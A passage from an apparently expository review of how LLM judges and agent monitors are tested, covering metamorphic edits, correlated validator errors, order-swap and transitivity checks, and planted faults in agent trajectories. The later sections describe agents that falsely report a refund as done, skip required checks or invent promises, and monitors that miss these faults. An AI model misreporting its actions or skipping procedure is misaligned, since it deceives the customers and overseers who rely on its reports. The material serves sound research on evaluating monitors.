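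Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. In one, a test meant to introduce a small misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?" This is a failure of realisation, because "apitpul" is not recognisable as a misspelling of "capital".

Other relations were sound for one task but not for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may legitimately raise a sentiment score. Zheng and colleagues use the change from "good" to "excellent" as an example of an edit that should not change the verdict. This is right for their example, which classifies sentences only as positive, neutral or negative, because both words are positive. On a finer scale, the same edit could legitimately change the verdict.

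Some false alarms met all three of SANE's conditions. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might answer "son" once and "successor" another time. Both answers are correct, but the software that compared their meanings reported a contradiction. Cho's co-author Terragni (2026) writes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score becomes part of the oracle. Graders that return a number or a pass/fail verdict avoid most of this problem, but their tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also part of the oracle. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the judge's random variation, valid tests will raise false alarms too.

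Repeating a test and keeping only the alarms that recur doesn't reliably remove false alarms, and can favour them. Cho and colleagues reran every failing test nine times. Among the hand-checked alarms, 46% of those caused by faulty edits recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. The faulty text is the same in every run, so a model that responds sensibly to it will keep failing the test.

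### What an automatic filter removes

Researchers can also try to remove faulty edits before counting the alarms. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, did this for small text classifiers. In one experiment, they deleted the word that a film-review classifier relied on most. Deleting a word such as "superb" can remove the review's opinion, in which case the classifier should change its answer. The answer changed in 17.57% of tests, but the rate fell to 1.71% after automatic filters removed edits that altered the meaning or read unnaturally.

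The filters also made mistakes. People checked a sample of edits from all the experiments. Of the 189 edits that the meaning filter had accepted, 179 (94.7%) kept the correct label, but so did 66 of the 108 it had rejected. A strict filter can make the remaining alarms more trustworthy, but it can also discard many valid tests, some of which may have revealed real faults.

For simple deletions, the meaning and fluency filters together accepted 37.5% of the edits, while people found only 19.3% both natural and faithful to the label. The 1.71% could therefore be too high or too low, and it also depends on whether clumsy text makes a test invalid. A classifier that changes its answer because of bad grammar has a weakness if its users sometimes make such mistakes.

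### Models that validate tests of models

In SANE's evaluation, a panel of three GPT-5.2 votes decided which tests were valid. As with repeated audits of a judge's explanations, extra votes from one model can't correct its consistent errors. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotators would give an independent estimate of the panel's error rate. Without that estimate, the 56.8% reflects only GPT-5.2's judgment of the tests' validity.

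Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. This is close to what a validator does when it checks whether an edit preserved the meaning. If $k$ models make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

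independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent votes would have made unanimous errors extremely rare. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people also disagreed, so agreement is probably more reliable on clearer edits. Three votes with the same correlation would be worth 1.7, and repeated votes from a single model are probably more alike than that.

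*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges supplied the evidence of about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more varied panel may gain so little. If two validators wrongly accept invalid tests at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same invalid test with probability

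$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two validators each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26), using a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families didn't help. Those experiments concerned factual claims, but the formula applies to any pair of validators.

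Shared errors can also make the better judge look worse. Suppose a recipe calls for a harmless rewording, but the editing model changes "may reduce fever" to "reduces fever". A validator that misses the lost hedge accepts the test. A judge that makes the same mistake keeps its verdict and passes, while a judge that detects the stronger claim changes its verdict and fails.

Something similar nearly happened with the padded sentences that Chen and colleagues had to discard. The checking model accepted the first batch of 46, but human annotators judged by majority vote that 67.4% of them changed the claim. Three revisions of the editing model's instructions didn't stop this, but the filter, enforced in code, reduced the share to 10.9%.

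Edits meant to change the verdict could fail too. When the model had to turn one observation into a general fact, the annotators confirmed the change in only 26 of 45 cases, and they mostly agreed that the other 19 had left the claim as it was. If those 19 had stayed in the test, a judge that correctly kept its verdict would have seemed insensitive to changes in the claim.

The model that writes the edits also affects the result. Hassell and colleagues tested the same judges with the same types of edit, but had two models write the text. The flip rate after harmless edits differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the rate at which judges detected deliberate damage differed by 7.5. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of the damage written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 67.6% of the damage written by Kimi K3. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless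 the report names the model that wrote the edits.

### Where people are still needed

Human review is most efficient at the level of recipes, because a mistake in one spoils every case made from it. SANE proposed 133 recipes, which someone who knows what the judge is for can read far faster than the 1,330 cases they could produce. For some edits, reviewers then don't need to check that each case follows its recipe. Code that swaps two answers, for example, leaves both texts unchanged, although someone still has to decide that order shouldn't matter.

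Long trajectories need more checking. Dev and colleagues at RAND accepted the generated edits for three sets of single answers without changes. For agent trajectories, they had to correct 14 of the 16 that a model had edited to break the rubric, but only 2 of the 16 edited to satisfy it. They attribute this mainly to the editing model's safety restrictions, which made it less likely to write harmful behaviour. Better editing models may reduce the work, but the worst cases will go untested if the model refuses to write them.

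For the remaining tests, reviewers can check random samples. If they read 100 alarms and find 62 justified, the 95% interval for the share of all alarms that are justified is about 52% to 72%. They should also read some of the tests that the validator rejected, because otherwise they won't notice valid tests it rejected by mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider, and recommends calibrating every pairing of judge and model against known answers. It makes sense to do the same for each pairing of a validator with the model that writes the edits.

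Terragni suggests a less laborious way to use imperfect tests. A team can start with five to ten relations suited to its own system, run them after every change and watch whether the failure rate drifts. Some false alarms are then tolerable, because they affect the old and new versions alike.

Comparing the number of alarms from two versions of a judge works less well when the new version is better at noticing faulty edits. Suppose that 30 of 100 supposedly harmless edits actually change the correct verdict. The old judge correctly changes its verdict on 10 of those 30 and wrongly changes it on 10 of the 70 harmless edits, which makes 20 alarms. The new judge correctly changes its verdict on 25 of the 30 and wrongly changes it on only 2 of the 70, which makes 27 alarms. The new judge therefore looks worse until someone reads the tests whose results changed.

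## Verdicts that cannot all be true together

Some metamorphic relations leave every text unchanged, which avoids the editing problems just described. They come from the logic of comparison and probability and link several verdicts on the same answers. Let $s(A)$ be the score a judge gives answer A. Let $J(A,B)$ be the judge's verdict when A comes first and B second, which is 1 if the judge prefers A, −1 if it prefers B, and 0 for a tie.

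| Condition | Formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two answers reverses the preference | $J(A,B) = -J(B,A)$ | The judge picks whichever answer comes first |
| Scores agree with comparisons | $J(A,B) = 1$ exactly when $s(A) > s(B)$ | A scores 4 and B scores 3, but B wins |
| Preferences form no cycle | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | C beats A |
| Probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one | $P(X) + P(\neg X) = 1$ | 0.7 for "correct" and 0.5 for "incorrect" |

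Suppose a judge scores three answers separately and gives A a 5, B a 4 and C a 3. In direct comparisons, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, and the last one also contradicts the scores. Reversing the last one would make all the verdicts consistent, but C may in fact be better than A. If the judge's only mistake in the comparisons was to prefer B to C, the true order is C, A, B, and the scores are wrong too.

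Any cycle in the comparisons includes at least one comparison that conflicts with the scores, because no three numbers satisfy $a > b > c > a$. But comparisons can also conflict with the scores without forming a cycle. For example, if the comparisons put A above B, B above C, and A above C, they form no cycle, but all three conflict with scores that rank C highest and A lowest.

### What an order swap measures

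The swap rates given earlier, from 25% to 76%, came from small models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of the pairs.

If a judge can declare ties, its flip rate depends on whether switching between a tie and a winner counts as a flip. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each in both orders. It picks the same winner both times for 60 pairs, declares a tie both times for 10, declares a tie in only one order for 20, and reverses its preference for 10. Its flip rate is 10% if only reversals count and 30% if every disagreement does.

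Other studies report how far a judge favours one position on average. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this for 21 judges as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, a consistent pair of verdicts gives each position one win, and a flipped pair gives both wins to the same position. A value of 0.192 therefore means at least 38% of pairs flipped. A value near zero is less informative because flips towards the first answer can cancel flips towards the second.

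With graded verdicts, one can separate the two influences for each pair. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes verdicts from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If $q$ is the judge's preference for a particular answer and $b$ its preference for the first position, the verdicts before and after the swap are $v_1 = q + b$ and $v_2 = -q + b$, so

$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

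A judge that returns +2 and then +1 has $q = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, so position influenced it three times as much as content. The formula assumes the steps of the scale are equal, and becomes unreliable near the ends, where a verdict can't get more extreme.

### TrustJudge

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured violations of the second and third conditions and proposed a remedy for both. They count a pair of answers $x$ and $y$ as a score-comparison conflict if

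$$(s_x > s_y \wedge J \le 0) \;\vee\; (s_x < s_y \wedge J \ge 0) \;\vee\; (s_x = s_y \wedge J \ne 0).$$

The count covers two kinds of transitivity violation. In a circular one, $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, but $x$ doesn't beat $z$. In the other, $x$ ties with $y$ and $y$ ties with $z$, but $x$ and $z$ don't tie. The reported rate is the share of sets of four (or five) answers that contain at least one violation. Larger sets have more chances to contain one, so the rate for Llama-3.1-70B rises from 7.2% for sets of four to 15.2% for sets of five.

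To remedy inconsistent scores, the judge rates an answer on a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one. The software then reads the probability that the model assigned to each possible score, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and uses them as weights to calculate an average score. It then converts that average to the original scale.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can distinguish answers that would otherwise get the same score. In an example from the paper, on the five-point scale, the judge gave one answer a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 3, but the average is 3.38. Another answer with a 95% chance of a 3 and a 5% chance of a 2 would also be most likely to get a 3, but its average would be 2.95.

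For comparisons, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and the software adds up the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose these are the probabilities:

| | $x$ wins | Tie | $y$ wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ shown first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $y$ shown first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The usual method would take the most likely outcome in each row and record a tie because the two disagree. TrustJudge declares $x$ the winner. An alternative version keeps the verdict from whichever order gives the text the lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicted the text better.

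Wang and colleagues tested the method on answers to questions from two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The table shows each rate before and after the remedy.

| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts | Transitivity violations, sets of four | Comparisons matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
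| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Consistency improved far more than accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, nearly three-quarters of the transitivity violations disappeared, but agreement with the reference rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Much of the gain probably comes from fewer ties. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one of the answers, and finer scores are seldom equal. Similarly, a method that rarely declares a tie has few chances to produce the second kind of transitivity violation. Even breaking ties at random improves accuracy when the reference names a winner, because a tie is then always wrong and a random choice is right half the time.

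The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, which not every provider reveals. In the paper's set-up, the software received only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so it had probabilities for at most a fifth of the scores on a 100-point scale.

### Distance from a valid ordering

Feng and colleagues, whose order swaps appeared in the first section, built a test suite named SAGE, unrelated to the SANE tool. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. Feng and colleagues compute two measures. The first is the share of pairs whose two verdicts disagree:

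$$\mathrm{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[J(A_i,A_j) \ne -J(A_j,A_i)\big].$$

The second, TOV, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed. In the easy set, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Judge | Flipped pairs, easy | Flipped pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
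|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent of 13 judges, all now at least a generation old. The human figures come from 50 questions, and a different person judged each order, so these figures measure disagreement between people as well as individual inconsistency.

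TOV adds little to the flip rate for these models. Every flipped pair needs at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times the flip rate. On the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 of the 4.08 changes for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.54 of 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Hardly any contradictions remain once the flips are repaired. TOV gives a slightly better lower bound on errors. If the true qualities form a ranking, at least 4.08 of Gemini's 30 verdicts per hard question (13.6%) were wrong. The flip rate alone gives a lower bound of 12.5%.

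Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair, flips fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. Panels of different models also helped, by 2% to 15%. Debate between copies of one model usually made results worse, and on the easy set it raised one small Qwen model's flip rate from 12.9% to 33.4%.

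Scores and comparisons also often disagreed. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its comparisons for 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. Two unrelated rankings without ties would match for about half of the pairs, so equal scores probably account for many of the mismatches on the hard set.

### Eight summaries and 56 triples

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked only for cycles. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on four criteria, such as fluency, and always had to name a winner. Averaged over the articles, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge and criterion, but between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency.

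Most of the contrast is arithmetic. Eight summaries form

$$\binom{8}{3} = \frac{8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6}{3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 56$$

triples, so a rate of 2% already amounts to $0.02 \times 56 \approx 1.1$ cycles per article. With 20 summaries there would be 1,140 triples, and the same rate would put about 23 cycles in an average article. The share of articles with a cycle therefore depends heavily on how many summaries each one has, and it can't be compared across studies that use different numbers.

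Cycles also tend to occur in groups. Suppose the judge's verdicts form a perfect ranking, except that the last summary beats the first. That one verdict produces six cycles, because each of the six summaries in between forms a cycle with the first and last. Reversing two neighbours in the ranking produces none, because the result is another valid ranking. A cycle is therefore a sign of a larger disagreement than a single flip between close summaries.

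When Mistral-Small judged coherence, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) for the worst article were cycles. That is no better than tossing a coin for every comparison, which would give 25% on average.

Passing the cycle test is weaker evidence about a judge than failing it, because a biased judge can still pass. If the summaries are always shown in the same order, a judge that always picks the first one produces a consistent ranking with no cycles. Swapping the order of a pair would expose this bias immediately, because the judge's pick would change.

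Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest comparisons needed to remove every cycle. On coherence, agreement with the human ranking rose by 0.07 for one judge, fell by 0.07 for another and did not change for the other two. With eight systems, a change of 0.07 means that one pair swapped places. They recommend using cycles to find articles that need a human reader, which is more promising than automatic repair.

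### Probabilities that do not add up

Some judges return a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. If the same judge gives a 50% chance that the answer is incorrect, the two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

The early work on this check concerned models that forecast world events, where nobody can score a forecast until the event happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten logical rules. One was negation, and another was that an event can't be likelier than something it implies. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a forecast $p$ and a forecast $p'$ of the negation, it is

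$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')} + \sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1 and give $V \approx 0.01$, which the researchers used as the threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, but they give $V \approx 0.06$ because errors near 0 and 1 cost a bettor more.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets. Across the forecasters, the combined violation scores correlated with forecasting error at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the negation check alone, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate. They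 point out that a forecaster can pass the negation check by always answering 50%.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers when they are asked related questions separately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for related probabilities, either in separate chats or in one. For nearly every combination of model and probability rule, answers from separate chats broke the rule in more than half the scenarios. Within one chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Gemma-4-31B had a single violation in 30 scenarios. Graders usually score each case in a fresh call, so the separate-chat rates are the relevant ones.

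The size of the violation also depends on how the software obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the average violation of the negation rule for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model wrote it out as a number.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved consistency and accuracy together in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A GPT-5.1 forecaster answered clusters of related questions, and a smaller model trained for the purpose read all the forecasts with their reasoning and revised them. The squared error on the negation rule fell by 89%, and the Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome) improved by 9.3%.

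Two of their baselines show that the two goals are only loosely connected. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. For the 0.7 and 0.5 above, this method subtracts 0.1 from each, regardless of which one was wrong. Using an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

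### Brocai and Becker's objection

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that overall consistency rates can lead evaluators to reject good judges. Most people who use pairwise verdicts want a ranking. Verdicts mostly flip when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, and these flips hardly affect the ranking.

Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into a ranking. Each item $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$. If $\Delta = \theta_i - \theta_j$ is the gap between two items, $i$ beats $j$ with probability

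$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The model fits the strengths by making the observed verdicts as likely as possible, so the cost of a flipped verdict is the change in its log-probability. The opposite outcome has probability $\sigma(-\Delta)$, and therefore

$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log\frac{1 + e^{\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \log e^{\Delta} = \Delta.$$

The penalty for a flip equals the gap between the two items' scores. At a gap of 0.1, the better item wins 52.5% of the time, so even a judge that follows the model perfectly will disagree with itself about half the time when it repeats a comparison. At a gap of 4, the better item wins 98.2% of the time, two verdicts disagree in only about 3.5% of cases, and the penalty for a flip is forty times as large. Flips on close pairs are therefore expected and largely average out, but a flip on a distant pair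 is evidence of a real misjudgment. A consistency rate that weights all pairs equally mostly reflects the harmless flips on close pairs.

Brocai and Becker tested this with six small judges on two sets of 200 human-rated texts, one of reading passages and one of student essays. They correlated several measures with how well each judge's ranking matched the human ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Corrected p-value |
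|---|---|---|
| Consistency under order swaps, all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Same, closest quarter of pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |
| Same, most widely separated quarter | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Share of non-transitive triples | −0.608 | 0.174 |

Gemma-3-4B, the extreme case, kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of reading passages when the two passages switched places. On the rest, it always chose the passage shown first. Its ranking still correlated with the human ranking at 0.676, almost the same as the 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs.

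The objection also applies to TrustJudge's definition of a transitivity violation. Suppose three answers have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and a judge can detect only differences of 2 or more. It will correctly report that the first ties with the second, the second ties with the third, and the third beats the first. TrustJudge would count these verdicts as a violation. In Brocai and Becker's data, nearly all the non-transitive triples were of this kind, and none was a true cycle.

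### Where close pairs still matter

Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs matter more when the ranked systems are close, as they are at the top of a leaderboard. A gap of 0.1 gives the better system a win rate of 52.5%, and an evaluator needs about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish that from 50%. If one system always came first, a judge that ignored content and picked the first answer on a tenth of the pairs would shift the win rate by about 5 points, twice the better system's advantage. The argument that such errors average out depends on every pair appearing in both orders.

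The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The correlations rest on 12 points, which come from six judges measured twice. With so few points, a correlation of 0.559 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. Its p-value was about 0.07 before the correction for testing five measures. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that consistency on distant pairs is informative than to the claim that overall consistency is not. Both sets of texts come from education, and Brocai and Becker note that the results may not carry over to leaderboards or question answering.

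A flip can matter for a single case even if it hardly affects the ranking. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference verdicts. On pairs where swapping the answers' order flipped the verdict, the first verdict matched the reference 47% to 51% of the time. This is nearly inevitable, because when a judge picks a different winner in each order, exactly one pick is right. A pipeline that acts on one of these verdicts, for instance to choose which answer to show a user, does about as well as choosing at random. On pairs that didn't flip, the verdict matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time, so at least three in ten of the stable verdicts were wrong too.

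Brocai and Becker's preferred measure has a practical drawback. They used human ratings to find the widely separated pairs, and an evaluator who has those ratings can compare the rankings directly. SAGE's easy set can substitute for the ratings because its answers come from models known to differ in ability. Across SAGE's 13 judges, the flip rate on that set correlated at 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial questions, which fits Brocai and Becker's prediction. An evaluator can build a similar set by pairing answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, and report the flip rate on those pairs separately from the rate on answers of similar quality.

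## Checking monitors that judge what an agent did

Judging what an agent did is harder than judging a single answer. The evidence for the verdict may be in one tool result hundreds of steps before the end. The agent can reach the right final state even though it skipped a required check, and its closing message may be false. But code can compare a monitor's verdict with the tool calls and results in the trajectory, while a verdict on an essay has no similar record to be compared with.

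### A refund that never went through

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of \$80 on order 1042, and the tool log looks like this:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_customer | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | lookup_order(1042) | One item, \$80 |
| 3 | check_eligibility(1042) | Eligible |
| 4 | issue_refund(1042, 80) | Error: payment service timed out |
| 5 | reply | "Your refund of \$80 is on its way." |

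The monitor reports "refund completed". It may have believed the closing message, or noticed the call in step 4 and overlooked the error. Let $c_t$ be the call at step $t$ and $r_t$ its result. For an order $o$ and an amount $a$, the invariant is

$$\text{completed}(o,a) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t:\ c_t = \text{issue\_refund}(o,a) \,\wedge\, r_t = \text{success}.$$

No step in the log satisfies the right-hand side, so the verdict contradicts the log. A rule that only searched for the name "issue_refund" would have accepted the verdict. The monitor should return the order number and amount in separate fields, because extracting them from prose can introduce more errors.

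The converse is also worth checking. Every successful refund call should appear in the monitor's account, or the monitor may overlook a second refund that the agent issued by retrying. A third rule concerns the procedure:

$$c_t = \text{issue\_refund}(o,a) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists u<t:\ c_u = \text{check\_eligibility}(o) \,\wedge\, r_u = \text{eligible}.$$

If the log breaks this rule and the monitor reports "procedure followed", the verdict is wrong even if the customer got the right amount.

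A violation of the first rule doesn't prove that the customer wasn't refunded. The payment service may have processed the refund before the connection timed out, or the log may be incomplete. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, a benchmark of agents that audit hospital records, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that their counts of tool calls are too low for agents that reach the tools through a shell or a script. A refund issued that way would seem to be missing. The opposite error can occur if the grader's own actions end up in the agent's record, as they did in HAL's, because a refund issued by the grader would then satisfy the rule. The payment system's ledger is better evidence than the agent's log, and if neither settles the matter, the checker should return "undecided".

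### Faults planted in correct trajectories

Rules like these cover only the faults someone anticipated, so evaluators also use language models as monitors. To test such monitors without human labels, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. A fixed script handles each request correctly, and an automatic test confirms that it breaks no rule and reaches the right outcome. Any alarm a monitor raises on the script's trajectories is therefore a false positive.

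A second program plants one fault at a known step and reruns the edited calls in a fresh environment, so the tool results are what the faulty calls would really produce. The desk will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility, because otherwise an agent couldn't reach the right outcome by a forbidden route.

The test set has 100 clean trajectories and 50 for each of six faults:

- fetching the order again instead of the refund policy
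- looking up the policy for an invented product
- skipping the eligibility check
- refunding an unauthorised amount
- stopping early
- adding an invented promise to the reply

The first four leave the reply exactly as it was. In 125 of those 200 cases the outcome is right as well.

Mohammadi gave the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model two jobs. As an outcome judge, it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. As a step judge, it saw the whole trajectory and had to check each step. The usual measure is *recall*, the share of faulty trajectories that a judge flags. Mohammadi also subtracted the judge's verdict on the clean original $\tau_i^0$ from its verdict on each faulty trajectory $\tau_i$, counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0:

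$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_i^0)\big].$$

| | Outcome judge: flagged | Outcome judge: $\Delta$ | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right outcome | 43% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Reply unchanged, wrong outcome | 73% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Stopped early | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
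| Clean | 33% | | 0% | |

The outcome judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the reply, so its $\Delta$ for such faults has to be zero. Its recall on them still looked good, but that recall measured only how readily the judge raised alarms. It objected to 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, and it objected just as often when one of those refunds contained a hidden fault. When the same prompts were run on a newer version of the software that serves the model, its recall on the four hidden faults fell from 34–76%, depending on the fault, to 20–26%.

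As a step judge, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are justified, was 0.85.

The 14-billion-parameter step judge did much better, but 100 clean trajectories are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The judge raised no alarms on them, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real episodes were faulty, nearly half of the judge's alarms would be false.

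### Reading every step without checking the reply

The step judge was weakest at catching invented promises. One reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the trajectory with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four such invented sentences, it caught the one about a voucher in all 8 cases and the other three in only 1 of 42 cases combined.

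Taking a majority of three verdicts didn't help, because in 32 of the 42 cases the majority missed, none of the three had flagged the fault. Extending the refund invariant might help. A model would list the actions claimed in the reply, and code would look for a successful call behind each one. The desk has no tool for cancelling subscriptions, so a claim to have cancelled one would fail at once.

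A judge's instructions affect which faults it catches, as does the information it is shown. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was sound, $\Delta$ on the hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still caught all the skipped checks and wrong amounts, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent had fetched the order instead of the policy.

Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi let the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself, and the rules and the outcome check found 13 faulty episodes, all cases where the agent had stopped early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, but 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted version ends with a holding message. In the seven episodes the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that read like a resolution.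 The gap is large, although there were only 13 natural faults and the same model was both agent and judge.

Rules can also fit artificial data too closely. One rule that required agents to use tools in the scripted order caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on the clean scripts. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 natural episodes that had passed the other checks.

### BabelJudge's nine edits

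*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a similar test for judges that compare two trajectories. The judge sees a correct reference and a damaged copy of it, in both orders.

| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Change the value of an argument | Attention to arguments |
| Remove a required argument | Attention to arguments |
| Add a meaningless argument | Attention to arguments |
| Replace a tool's name with another from the same trajectory | Choice of tool |
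| Insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist | Detection of invented calls |
| Delete a step before the last | Completeness |
| Alter the result that a tool returned | Attention to tool results |
| Cut the trajectory off halfway | Completeness |
| Repeat steps at the end | Preference for length |

KC reports no results for these edits. Its published figures are for a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model comparing ordinary text answers in four languages, with ten reference answers per language. The model chose the undamaged answer in 83.5% of decisions in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict with the answers in either order for only 48% of pairs. KC also combines accuracy and biases into a reliability score and describes a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili. But the scores are 0.714 and 0.550, a gap of 16 points, which is slightly smaller than the gap in accuracy.

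The agent edits need care before use, because deleting a redundant step may improve a trajectory and a tool may ignore a meaningless argument. KC describes no replay like Mohammadi's, so a weather query for "siraP" might still return the weather in Paris, and that mismatch gives the judge an extra clue. Choosing between two versions is also easier than a monitor's usual task, because a monitor in use has no clean copy for comparison.

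### RAND's agent tests

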